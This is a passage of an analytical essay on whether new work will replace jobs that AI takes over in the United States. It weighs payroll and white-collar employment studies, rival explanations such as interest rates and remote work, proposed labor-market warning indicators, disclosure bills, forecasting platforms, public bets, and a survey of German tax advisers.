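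Other sources were even more optimistic. In September, The Economist wrote of an AI jobs boom. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Goldman Sachs economists had found workers and vacancies better matched than before the pandemic, and that AI was the reason. In the newsletter *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, labor economist Berger (2026) saw growing evidence that the year's recovery was regaining momentum. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), and the government raised its estimates for August and September by a combined 84,000.

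If AI is behind some of these jobs, it matters which ones. Companies are spending heavily on data centers and need workers to build and wire them. These jobs fit Hansen's view that investment booms create employment, but they may last only as long as the boom. They also don't show whether new work will replace the work that the finished machines take over.

The gloomiest figures came in November from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. It would have about 33.4 million, or 1.5 million more, if employment had kept to its path from 2005 to 2019.

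White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so lost jobs make up less than half of the gap. The rest is growth that the old trend implied but that didn't happen. White-collar employment would not necessarily have kept growing at that pace, and a trend drawn from different years would give a different gap.

The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so total employment rose by about 3.7 million. The optimists' figures are therefore compatible with the loss of office jobs, but these totals don't show whether the new jobs pay as well, or whether anybody who lost an office job got one.

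The Burning Glass researchers say the missing workers were mostly never hired, rather than laid off, which agrees with the payroll study. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and trade

AI may not be the only cause of the white-collar figures, according to the research that produced them. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022. Before ChatGPT was released, borrowing had already become more expensive, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic had reason to stop.

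Iscenko and Millet (2026) use this timing to offer a rival explanation of the payroll study's findings. Millet is the chief economist of Google, which also sells AI. They found that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply for the rest of the year. When hiring stops, employment falls gradually as people leave and nobody replaces them. A decline that began in November 2022 could therefore be a delayed result of a hiring freeze that began in the spring. The decline would appear first among workers aged 22 to 25 because their numbers depend most on new hires.

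Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates are a poor explanation for why entry-level hiring fell so much more in occupations exposed to AI. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be among the least exposed. Adjusting for this sensitivity only narrows the gap from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected offices.

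The longer record is more persuasive. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by late 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. If over-hiring were the whole explanation, the decline should have stopped then. It continued for more than three years, even after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. Excluding technology companies, where over-hiring is most often suspected, makes little difference.

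Tariffs would tend to narrow the gap, because they raise costs for manufacturers and shops, many of whose workers are in less exposed occupations. Offshoring office work fits the pattern better, since companies can move abroad many of the jobs that people can do from home. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower growth in the more exposed occupations even among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Offshoring is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

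Remote work may also have weakened the hiring of beginners, because they are harder to train at a distance. A 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weak hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce this with payroll data and could not. Fairlie and Wu found signs of higher unemployment among graduates in occupations that allow remote work, which gives the explanation some support.

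Employers' accounts are mixed. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) describes a January report in which the Federal Reserve's regional banks judged that AI had had a limited effect on employment so far. A staffing company near Boston said AI had played no part in recent layoffs at larger companies, while an IT company had paused hiring because it was considering using AI instead.

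Interest rates and over-hiring explain the start of the decline better than AI does, because early chatbots could replace few workers and hiring was already falling. These two factors are a weaker explanation for why the gap kept widening in 2025 and 2026. AI is a plausible cause of the later widening, though nobody has yet isolated its effect.

### Pay and the labor share

In the payroll study, base pay differed little between more and less exposed workers. Young new hires' starting pay had no obvious relation to exposure. But base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a large part of earnings in some of the most exposed jobs. Pay also tends to change slowly, so employers may stop hiring long before they offer lower pay.

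In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment company Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's data on what people do with Claude. In occupations with heavy use, they found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no effect on employment. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

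The estimated effect was largest among service workers, at 24.3 percent, and was not significant among top earners. This is a strange pattern for a technology that mostly does office work, so another cause is more likely. For example, wages in low-paid services rose unusually fast just after the pandemic, so their slower growth later may have nothing to do with AI. The payroll study uses data on individual workers' pay, so its finding deserves more weight.

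Employees' pay and benefits now make up roughly half of American gross domestic income, compared with well over 55 percent around 1970.

The decline in employees' share of gross domestic income is consistent with machines taking over tasks faster than people gain new ones, but much of it came long before companies used language models. The share can also fall without anybody losing a task, because gross domestic income includes profits, the wear on machines and some taxes. This can happen if companies buy a lot of computers that wear out in a few years, or if importers pay higher tariffs.

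A fall in labor's share of income also doesn't refute the wage version of the new-jobs argument, which is about typical pay, because pay can rise while that share falls.

### Amodei's forecast

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. It is fair to score this as a forecast with a deadline of May 2030, because he gave two numbers and a time limit, and most people understood it as a forecast. Taken literally, though, a statement that something "could" happen isn't proved wrong if it doesn't.

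The earliest date he allowed has passed, and unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026. To reach 10 percent by May 2030, it would have to rise by 5.8 percentage points in just under four years. This is possible, since unemployment rose from 5 to 10 percent in about two years in the recession of 2007–09, though governments then had a good idea of how to bring it down again.

The claim about entry-level jobs is harder to score because Amodei didn't define them or say whether to count from 2025 or from an earlier trend. The closest available measure is the payroll study's shortfall among young exposed workers, which grew from 15 to 19 percent in 11 months. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030. The current 19 percent is far below half, and the loss of entry-level jobs would have to speed up for Amodei to be right on this measure. That could happen, since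 AI is improving quickly.

The forecast has therefore neither failed nor come true. Suppose someone was 60 percent confident in it and thought that, if it was right, unemployment was equally likely to reach 10 percent at any time between May 2026 and May 2030. About a tenth of that period had passed by October 2026, so by the same calculation as for Anna's forecast, their confidence should have dropped to 57 percent. If unemployment still hasn't reached 10 percent by May 2028, their confidence should drop to 43 percent, and if it still hasn't a year later, to 27 percent.

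Amodei has since restated his view several times. In June 2026 he suggested that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property" of AI. That statement has no date or number, so replacing his original forecast with it would make his position harder to test. Optimists who cite the calm of 2026 as proof that he was wrong also make their position harder to test.

### Which versions these data test

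Danish workers already have tasks that didn't exist before chatbots, which confirms the minimal claim that some new kinds of work will appear. We can infer little from this about whether there will be enough work.

The employment version has held so far in the United States as a whole. Among the youngest workers in the payroll study, growth in other occupations has not quite made up for the decline in exposed ones, but the national surveys are less discouraging. The evidence on the wage version conflicts. The longer job searches that Kaymak describes are a bad sign for the displaced-worker version, though the data don't identify who lost a job to AI. The displaced-worker version also doesn't cover people who never got hired, who are the clearest losers so far.

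The data since 2022 are not yet a serious test of whether new work can replace what AI takes over, because AI hasn't taken over much. Many people use it, but most use it lightly. Even at the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided both the tools and training, only 28 percent of workers used a chatbot every day, and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day.

If AI had eliminated 1 percent of American jobs and no new work had appeared, the share of adults in work would have fallen by only about 0.6 percentage points, because about 60 percent of adults work. A good year for the economy could hide a drop that small. An optimist might have put the chance of steady employment in 2026 at 95 percent and a pessimist at 90, so the steady employment observed is only slight evidence for the optimist's view.

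## Early signs that adaptation is failing

If new work stops making up for lost work, total employment will probably be one of the last figures to drop, because employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anybody, and people can take worse jobs before they give up on work. But the new-jobs argument depends on a series of steps, and researchers can measure most of them separately. The delays in this table are approximate, and BLS stands for the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

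| Step | What to count | Who publishes it, and how late | What else moves it | Warning sign, and for which version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines cut costs | Output per hour of work | BLS, five weeks after each quarter | Booms and slumps | None by itself |
| Somebody has more to spend | Labor share | BLS and the Commerce Department, one to two months after each quarter | Market power, tariffs, wear on machines | A long fall while output per hour rises (wage) |
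| New tasks appear | New titles in job advertisements and census answers | Private firms, within weeks; researchers, after two years or more | New names for old jobs | Few new titles (employment) |
| Employers hire people for them | Pay premium on the newest titles | Researchers, after two years or more | Which people apply | No premium (wage) |
| | Years until machines take over a new task | Nobody | How researchers define a task | A short and shrinking time (employment and wage) |
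| | Hiring rate; share of under-30s in new work | BLS, five weeks after each month; researchers, after two years or more | Interest rates, earlier over-hiring | Fewer beginners hired, with no rise elsewhere (employment) |
| Displaced workers get the jobs | Share with work, and their pay, after one and three years | BLS, every two years, but not at fixed times after the job loss | Recessions, early retirement | Low figures (displaced-worker) |
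| The whole chain | Share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs | BLS, about a week after each month | Recessions, child care, illness | A lasting fall (employment) |

Output per hour is a check on the other measurements. If it grows no faster than usual, machines probably aren't taking over much work, so high employment doesn't then test the argument.

Job advertisements are the fastest source of new titles. But an advertisement doesn't prove that the employer hired anyone, and employers rename old jobs to attract applicants. Census answers come from people who have the job, but they reach researchers late. The March 2026 study by Autor and colleagues used answers only up to 2023.

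Job titles introduced since 2000 carried a pay premium of nearly 5 percent. If titles introduced in the late 2020s pay no more than older work from the start, the skills they require were probably never scarce. Autor and colleagues couldn't tell whether premiums fade because more people learn the skill or because demand for it falls. Machines learning the skill would be another possible reason, so a shrinking premium is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself show that adaptation is failing.

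Young people's entry into new work matters partly because one new job seems to lead to another. Of the workers who held new job titles in 1940, 19 percent also held one in 1950, compared with 7 percent of those who had held older titles. Among otherwise similar workers, those with a new title in 1940 were 1.3 percentage points more likely to move into an even newer one. Some may just have been unusually adaptable. But if experience explains the difference, a generation that misses its first chance at new work will be less likely to move into new jobs later.

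The government's survey can't show how displaced workers are doing exactly one year and three years after losing their jobs. Statisticians could measure this by following individuals through the wage reports that American employers already file every quarter for unemployment insurance. Those reports cover most employees, but they leave out most self-employed people and usually don't give a worker's occupation or the reason a job ended.

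Nobody regularly measures how long people keep a new task, although the stock of human work depends on it. A researcher could list 100 tasks that people first did for pay in 2027 and check every year which ones machines mostly do. This wouldn't take decades. If machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, then

average years a task stays with people = 1 / fraction taken over each year

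If machines took over 3 of the 100 tasks in the first year, the average would be about 33 years, and if they took over 40, it would be two and a half years. Machines presumably take over the easiest tasks first, which would make an estimate based on the first year too short, but fast progress in AI could make it too long. Several annual readings would give a much better estimate than one.

### Why unemployment is a poor alarm

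The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. Take a country where 60 million people have jobs and 2.6 million are looking for one:

unemployment rate = 2.6 / (60 + 2.6) ≈ 4.2 percent

If machines eliminate a million jobs, the unemployment rate rises to 5.8 percent if everyone who held them looks for another, but stays at 4.2 percent if they all give up looking.

American unemployment fell to 4.2 percent in June 2026 largely because 720,000 people left the labor force, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Labor Force Participation Rate Falls To Lowest In 50 years*. The share of people aged 16 and over who had or wanted a job dropped to 61.5 percent, the lowest since 1976 apart from the pandemic. CEPR, an American think tank, noted a sharp fall in the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs, even though that group's unemployment rate fell to 3.7 percent.

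This doesn't show that AI drove them out. Monthly figures are erratic, and prime-age employment was still close to its highest in decades. Fortune (2026) reports that lower immigration also reduces participation, because immigrants tend to be younger and foreign-born men are especially likely to work. But the unemployment rate alone would have made June look like a good month.

Unemployment also misses people who take worse jobs, and someone who has never had a job counts as unemployed only while they keep looking.

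Participation captures some of what unemployment misses, but it has its own long-term trends. Ahmad, Loa and colleagues (2026) report in *Hutchins Roundup* that participation among American men aged 25 to 54 fell from 95 percent in 1970 to 88 percent in 2015. A further fall of a point or two could therefore happen without AI. Chandar adds that participation also depends on whether people prefer work to other uses of their time.

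The best single figure is probably the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs, because it excludes most students and pensioners and counts everyone who has stopped looking for work as jobless. It can give a very different picture from the unemployment rate. The economist Bryan Caplan bet his colleague Tyler Cowen that American unemployment would fall below 5 percent within twenty years, and he won in about two. When he announced this on Econlib (2016), a reader replied that the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 would have been a better measure. That rate was still about 2 percentage points below its 2007 level.

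### Would the alarms have worked before?

Prime-age employment would not have shown the displacement of telephone operators, who were too small a group to affect it. Even the total number of operators fell by only about a sixth in the 1930s. Hiring of beginners would have shown the change, since the number of young women working as operators fell by about 60 percent. But that drop would have been a sign of displacement rather than failed adaptation, because young women in the affected cities found other work about as often as young women elsewhere. A warning sign based on hiring therefore also needs a measure of whether the same age group is getting jobs in other occupations.

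A survey of the displaced operators might also have missed the harm to them. About two-thirds of those in the Women's Bureau's survey had jobs a year later, about the same share as among displaced workers today. Researchers found the lasting harm to older operators only when they compared them with similar women in cities that had not switched.

The weaker creation of new tasks after 1987 would have been even harder to notice. Prime-age employment rose during the 1990s and reached a record in 2000. New job titles kept accumulating at about the usual rate. The labor share did not clearly fall until the early 2000s, about fifteen years after the change began, and economists did not publish the accounting that traced the fall to tasks until about fifteen years later.

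Most of these measurements would have given false alarms in recessions. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 7.9 percent in 2010 and 13.4 percent in June 2020, according to *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026) from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors automation. A financial crisis caused the first peak, and a pandemic caused the second. In every recession, hiring also slows and displaced workers have more trouble finding new jobs.

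### An illustration with thresholds

The thresholds below are an illustration. They are invented, and nobody has adopted them.

- **Early warning:** Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by at least 10 percent relative to less exposed ones, and jobs in other occupations have made up less than three-quarters of the loss.
- **Employment version fails:** The share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs is at least 2 percentage points below its starting level for three years in a row, and by the third year the country's output is above its previous peak.
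- **Wage version fails:** The employment version fails, or typical real pay in the third year is below its starting level.
- **Displaced-worker version fails:** Fewer than 60 percent of displaced workers have a job after one year, or fewer than half earn at least 90 percent of their old pay after three.

Suppose prime-age employment starts at 80.6 percent, so the threshold is 78.6 percent. Output grows every year, but the employment rate is 79.0 percent in 2028, 78.4 in 2029, 78.1 in 2030 and 77.9 in 2031. The employment version fails at the end of 2031, and the figures that confirm it come out in January 2032. A worker who lost her job in early 2028 would have waited nearly four years for that confirmation. The early warning does not refute the claim, but it comes much sooner, and the payroll study's figures for young workers have already triggered it.

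The condition about output is meant to filter out recessions. Applying the employment rule to the last four American downturns shows how well it works. The rates are approximate annual averages:

| Starting year | Starting rate | Line | Rates afterwards | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 79.7% | 77.7% | Lowest point 78.3% in 1992 | No |
| 2000 | 81.5% | 79.5% | 79.3%, 78.8% and 79.0% in 2002–04 | Yes, in 2004 |
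| 2007 | 79.9% | 77.9% | 75.8%, 75.1% and 75.1% in 2009–11 | Yes, in 2011 |
| 2019 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 75.6%, 77.6% and 79.9% in 2020–22 | No |

The 2011 alarm would have been mostly or entirely false. A financial crisis caused it, and the rate had recovered by 2019. The filter failed because employers usually start hiring again well after output recovers. The 2004 alarm is harder to judge. American factories lost nearly 3 million jobs between 2000 and 2003, some to machines and some to imports. At the time, new tasks were replacing only about half of the work that machines took over.

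A longer waiting period would remove some false alarms but also delay the real ones. A better remedy would be to require that employment has fallen more among people whose work AI can do than among everyone else. But displaced office workers who compete for jobs in shops and restaurants could push other people out of work, which would narrow the gap between the two groups.

### Proposals for better data

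In July 2026, a group of economists published a statement asking for better measurement of AI's effects. Fortune (2026) describes it as a request from people who admit that they can't see what is happening, rather than a policy platform or a set of predictions. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, has called much of the public debate over AI and employment "guesswork."

Monthly employment figures show how many jobs an industry lost but not why. Yank-Jacobs cites the economist Pedro Serodio's point that governments did not design their statistics to track monthly which tasks AI is taking over. Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect economic data in real time. Other researchers are trying to fill the gap by interviewing workers regularly and collecting data from the internet.

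Official plans are more modest. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal statistical agencies use data they already collect to study AI's effects, and that the Labor Department set up a research hub on the subject. The government is also revising its list of occupations for 2028, which could give some of the jobs AI has created their own entries.

Congress has considered going further. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, which mostly aim to improve data or pay for training. The most relevant is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Workplace Privacy Report (2025) explains that it would make the employers it covers report four numbers to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter:

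- people they laid off largely because AI had replaced or automated their work
- people they hired largely because of AI
- vacant positions they decided not to refill largely because of AI
- people they were retraining largely because of AI

Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026) announces a House version that would cover major companies and federal agencies. New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2026. According to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), the bill would require annual reports on how AI affects hiring, layoffs, hours and tasks, but the governor had not signed it by July 22.

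The best idea in the federal bill is to count unfilled positions. AT&T shrank its workforce largely by not replacing operators who left, and employers now seem to be doing something similar with beginners, so counting only layoffs would miss most of the change. The bill would still miss a growing company that uses AI instead of creating new positions, because there would be no vacated position to count.

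GovAI doubts that anybody can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and employers have reasons to give misleading answers. A manager whose sales are falling may tell investors that AI has made the company efficient, while another may blame the economy to avoid bad publicity. Questions about tasks would be easier to answer honestly. A company could report which tasks employees began doing in the past year and which of last year's new tasks software now does. If the same companies answered every year, their reports would give the first direct estimate of how long people do new tasks before software takes them over.

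### Surveys and forecasting platforms

The most detailed set of dated forecasts comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They chose labor force participation as their main labor market measure because it moves less with recessions than unemployment does and falls when people give up on working.

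The respondents also made forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, as cheaply and reliably as people work today. Economists gave it a 14 percent chance. Their median forecasts for participation were:

| | Start of 2030 | Start of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| If AI progress is slow | 61.5% | 59.2% |
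| If AI progress is rapid | 59.3% | 55.0% |

The participation rate was 62.6 percent in January 2025. Much of the expected decline is due to the aging population, not AI. Karger and colleagues estimate AI's part by comparing scenarios of rapid and slow AI progress. Participation would fall from 62 percent in February 2026 by 7 points by 2050 with rapid progress, and by 2.8 points with slow progress. The difference of 4.2 points equals about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million.

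The 2030 figure will be a weak test of these forecasts, even though they have numbers and dates, because the slow and rapid scenarios are only 2.2 points apart. Combining the economists' individual forecasts gives a range of about 57 to 65 percent for 2030, or 53 to 64 percent if progress is rapid, so most plausible outcomes would fit both. Participation had already fallen to 61.5 percent by June 2026. If it is 61 percent in 2030, judging AI's effect will require knowing how much of the fall came from retirement and lower immigration.

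Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the economic effects of highly capable AI, not about how fast AI would improve. The new-jobs argument is about those effects, so better tests of AI's abilities won't settle the dispute by themselves. The sample is small and may be unusual, though, since they contacted 4,866 experts to get it.

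Forecasting platforms update their predictions continuously. On December 5, 2026, Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gave these median forecasts for the United States:

| | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people employed, compared with 2025 | −0.9% | −2.2% |
| The same, if the economy grows | −0.4% | −1.2% |
| The same, if AI stops improving on benchmarks | +0.9% | +0.7% |
| Median hourly wage, compared with 2025 | +1.5% | +3.0% |
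| Output per hour, compared with 2025 | +15.4% | +27.5% |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 9.5% | 10.5% |

Because the population is growing, a 2.2 percent fall in employment would mean a larger fall in the share of adults with jobs. If the number of adults rises by 4 percent by 2035 and 60 percent of them had jobs at the start, that share would fall to about 56 percent. The employment version of the claim would then fail under most reasonable limits. In its first round of forecasts, Metaculus noted that the government projected employment to grow by about 3 percent, so at least one of the two forecasts will look clearly wrong by 2035.

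The forecasters also expect typical pay to be only slightly higher than in 2025, with output per hour growing about nine times as much as pay. That would meet the wage version's condition on pay, but the wage version would still fail because it includes the employment version, which would fail. The forecasters are very unsure of these forecasts. For employment in 2035, the middle half of their combined forecast runs from a fall of 11 percent to a rise of 5 percent, and only 61 people contributed to it.

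The question that assumes economic growth is a useful attempt to filter out recessions, but most markets have no such filter. Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk* reported in 2026 that traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, saw a 60 percent chance of unemployment above 8 percent at some point before 2030 and a 45 percent chance of a recession in 2027. If unemployment passes 8 percent, the traders will be paid the same whether the cause was AI or a banking crisis.

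### Public bets

Both sides of a bet must agree on a number, a date and a source, which removes many of the excuses for postponing a forecast. A bet can still be a bad test if the threshold is too easy to meet or if something other than AI can decide the outcome.

Robert Atkinson, the founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, won a bet he made in 2015 that American labor force participation would be above 60 percent and unemployment below 7.5 percent in June 2025. The result counts against predictions of mass joblessness by 2025, but machines had taken over too little work by then to test whether new jobs would replace the lost ones.

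His newer offer is riskier. In ITIF's *Hey, AI Job Doomers* (2025), he offered to bet $100 that the United States would have more white-collar jobs in September 2027 than in September 2025. By one count, the country has lost about 700,000 such jobs since April 2023, so he could easily lose. The two sides would first have to agree on which jobs are white-collar.

Senator Mark Warner said in March 2026 that unemployment among recent graduates was 9 percent and offered to bet that it would reach 30 or 35 percent before 2028. Atkinson accepted the bet in print and replied that the rate in December 2025 was 5.6 percent. The rate Warner predicted would be more than double the pandemic peak. Metaculus forecasters expect about 8 percent in 2027.

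In early 2017, an economist who writes on the blog Cafe Hayek (2025) offered to bet $10,000 that the annual labor force participation rate would not fall below 58.1 percent, its lowest on record, in any of the next 20 years. He renewed the offer in November 2025. Aging alone probably won't push the rate that low by 2037. But the rate could also fall more than 3 points from its June 2026 level, equivalent to about 9 million people, without him losing the bet.

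Vasco Grilo and the superforecaster David Manheim chose unemployment. Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, explains that he will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if the average rate in 2027 is above 8 percent, and that otherwise Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause of his. Manheim breaks even if the chance p satisfies

2,000 × p = 1,000 × (1 − p), so p = 1/3

His acceptance therefore suggests that he put the chance at one in three or higher. It doesn't show how much of that chance he attributed to AI.

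In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer, an AI skeptic, offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that the American economy as a whole would still be normal on February 14, 2029. DeBoer chose economic statistics because they are "more-or-less objective and measurable," while people can keep redefining terms such as AGI (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*). He would win only if every condition held. Unemployment must be no higher than 18 percent, participation among people aged 25 to 54 must be at least 68 percent, and no occupational category may have lost half its jobs. Other conditions cover output and productivity.

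Some of these limits are too loose. Prime-age participation could fall by about 15 points, a disaster without precedent in modern America, without breaking deBoer's limit. He told Kling that he found it hard to choose limits that a catastrophe unrelated to AI wouldn't break, since the pandemic had pushed unemployment to 15 percent only a few years earlier.

The condition on occupations is too strict. zeshen, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, sided with deBoer on everything else but thought that some small category might well lose half its jobs. A forecaster quoted on Metaculus notes that the number of photographic process workers halved between 2010 and 2015, while the economy as a whole was recovering. Traders in Manifold's prediction market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put the chance that all the conditions hold at 61 percent. The other 39 percent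 can't be read as the chance of an economic upheaval, because one shrinking trade would be enough to lose the bet.

None of these bets is about new work itself. The closest is a statement by Amodei, reported by the Carnegie Endowment, that he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully balancing the losses, but he named no measure or stake. A bet on how many of the tasks that are new in 2027 people will still be doing in 2032 would test the central disagreement more directly, and a recession would be less likely to determine the result.

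### What employers expect

Employers decide whether people or machines do a new task, so their plans could give an earlier signal than employment figures. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested this with German tax advisers, whose work largely involves rules and documents. They invited everyone on the official register between November 2024 and April 2025 and received 1,736 usable answers.

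The advisers first estimated how much of the work in four tax occupations machines could already do. Brüll and colleagues then showed a random three-quarters of them estimates from a government research institute. These were much higher than most advisers had guessed, at 100 percent of core tasks for tax clerks and 62 percent for advisers. Advisers who saw the estimates for all four occupations raised their own estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points on average. Because the advisers who saw the estimates were chosen at random, later differences between the groups show the effect of the information.

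The information made advisers more likely to expect certain new tasks to become relevant, by 4.8 percentage points for prompt engineering, 3.9 for legal technology, 2.8 for quality assurance and 1.4 for compliance. They also expected profits to grow by 2.6 points more, but wages by only 0.3 points more. Neither their hiring and dismissal plans for the next three years nor the number of vacancies they advertised changed measurably.

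German tax firms that learned that software could do all of a clerk's core tasks didn't plan to dismiss clerks, a finding optimists can cite. But clerks were scarce, with more than three vacancies for every unemployed clerk, and the law reserves some filings for licensed advisers. Employers with plenty of applicants and no such legal protection might react differently.

The advisers also named the new tasks before they were common, so people in the trade can foresee some new work a few years ahead. The advisers expected these tasks to arrive without extra hiring, much as Danish workers took on new tasks without working longer hours. Machines were already learning to do prompt engineering, the task for which the advisers' expectations rose most. If Brüll and colleagues asked the same firms again in 2028, they could find out which expected tasks had appeared and whether people were doing them.
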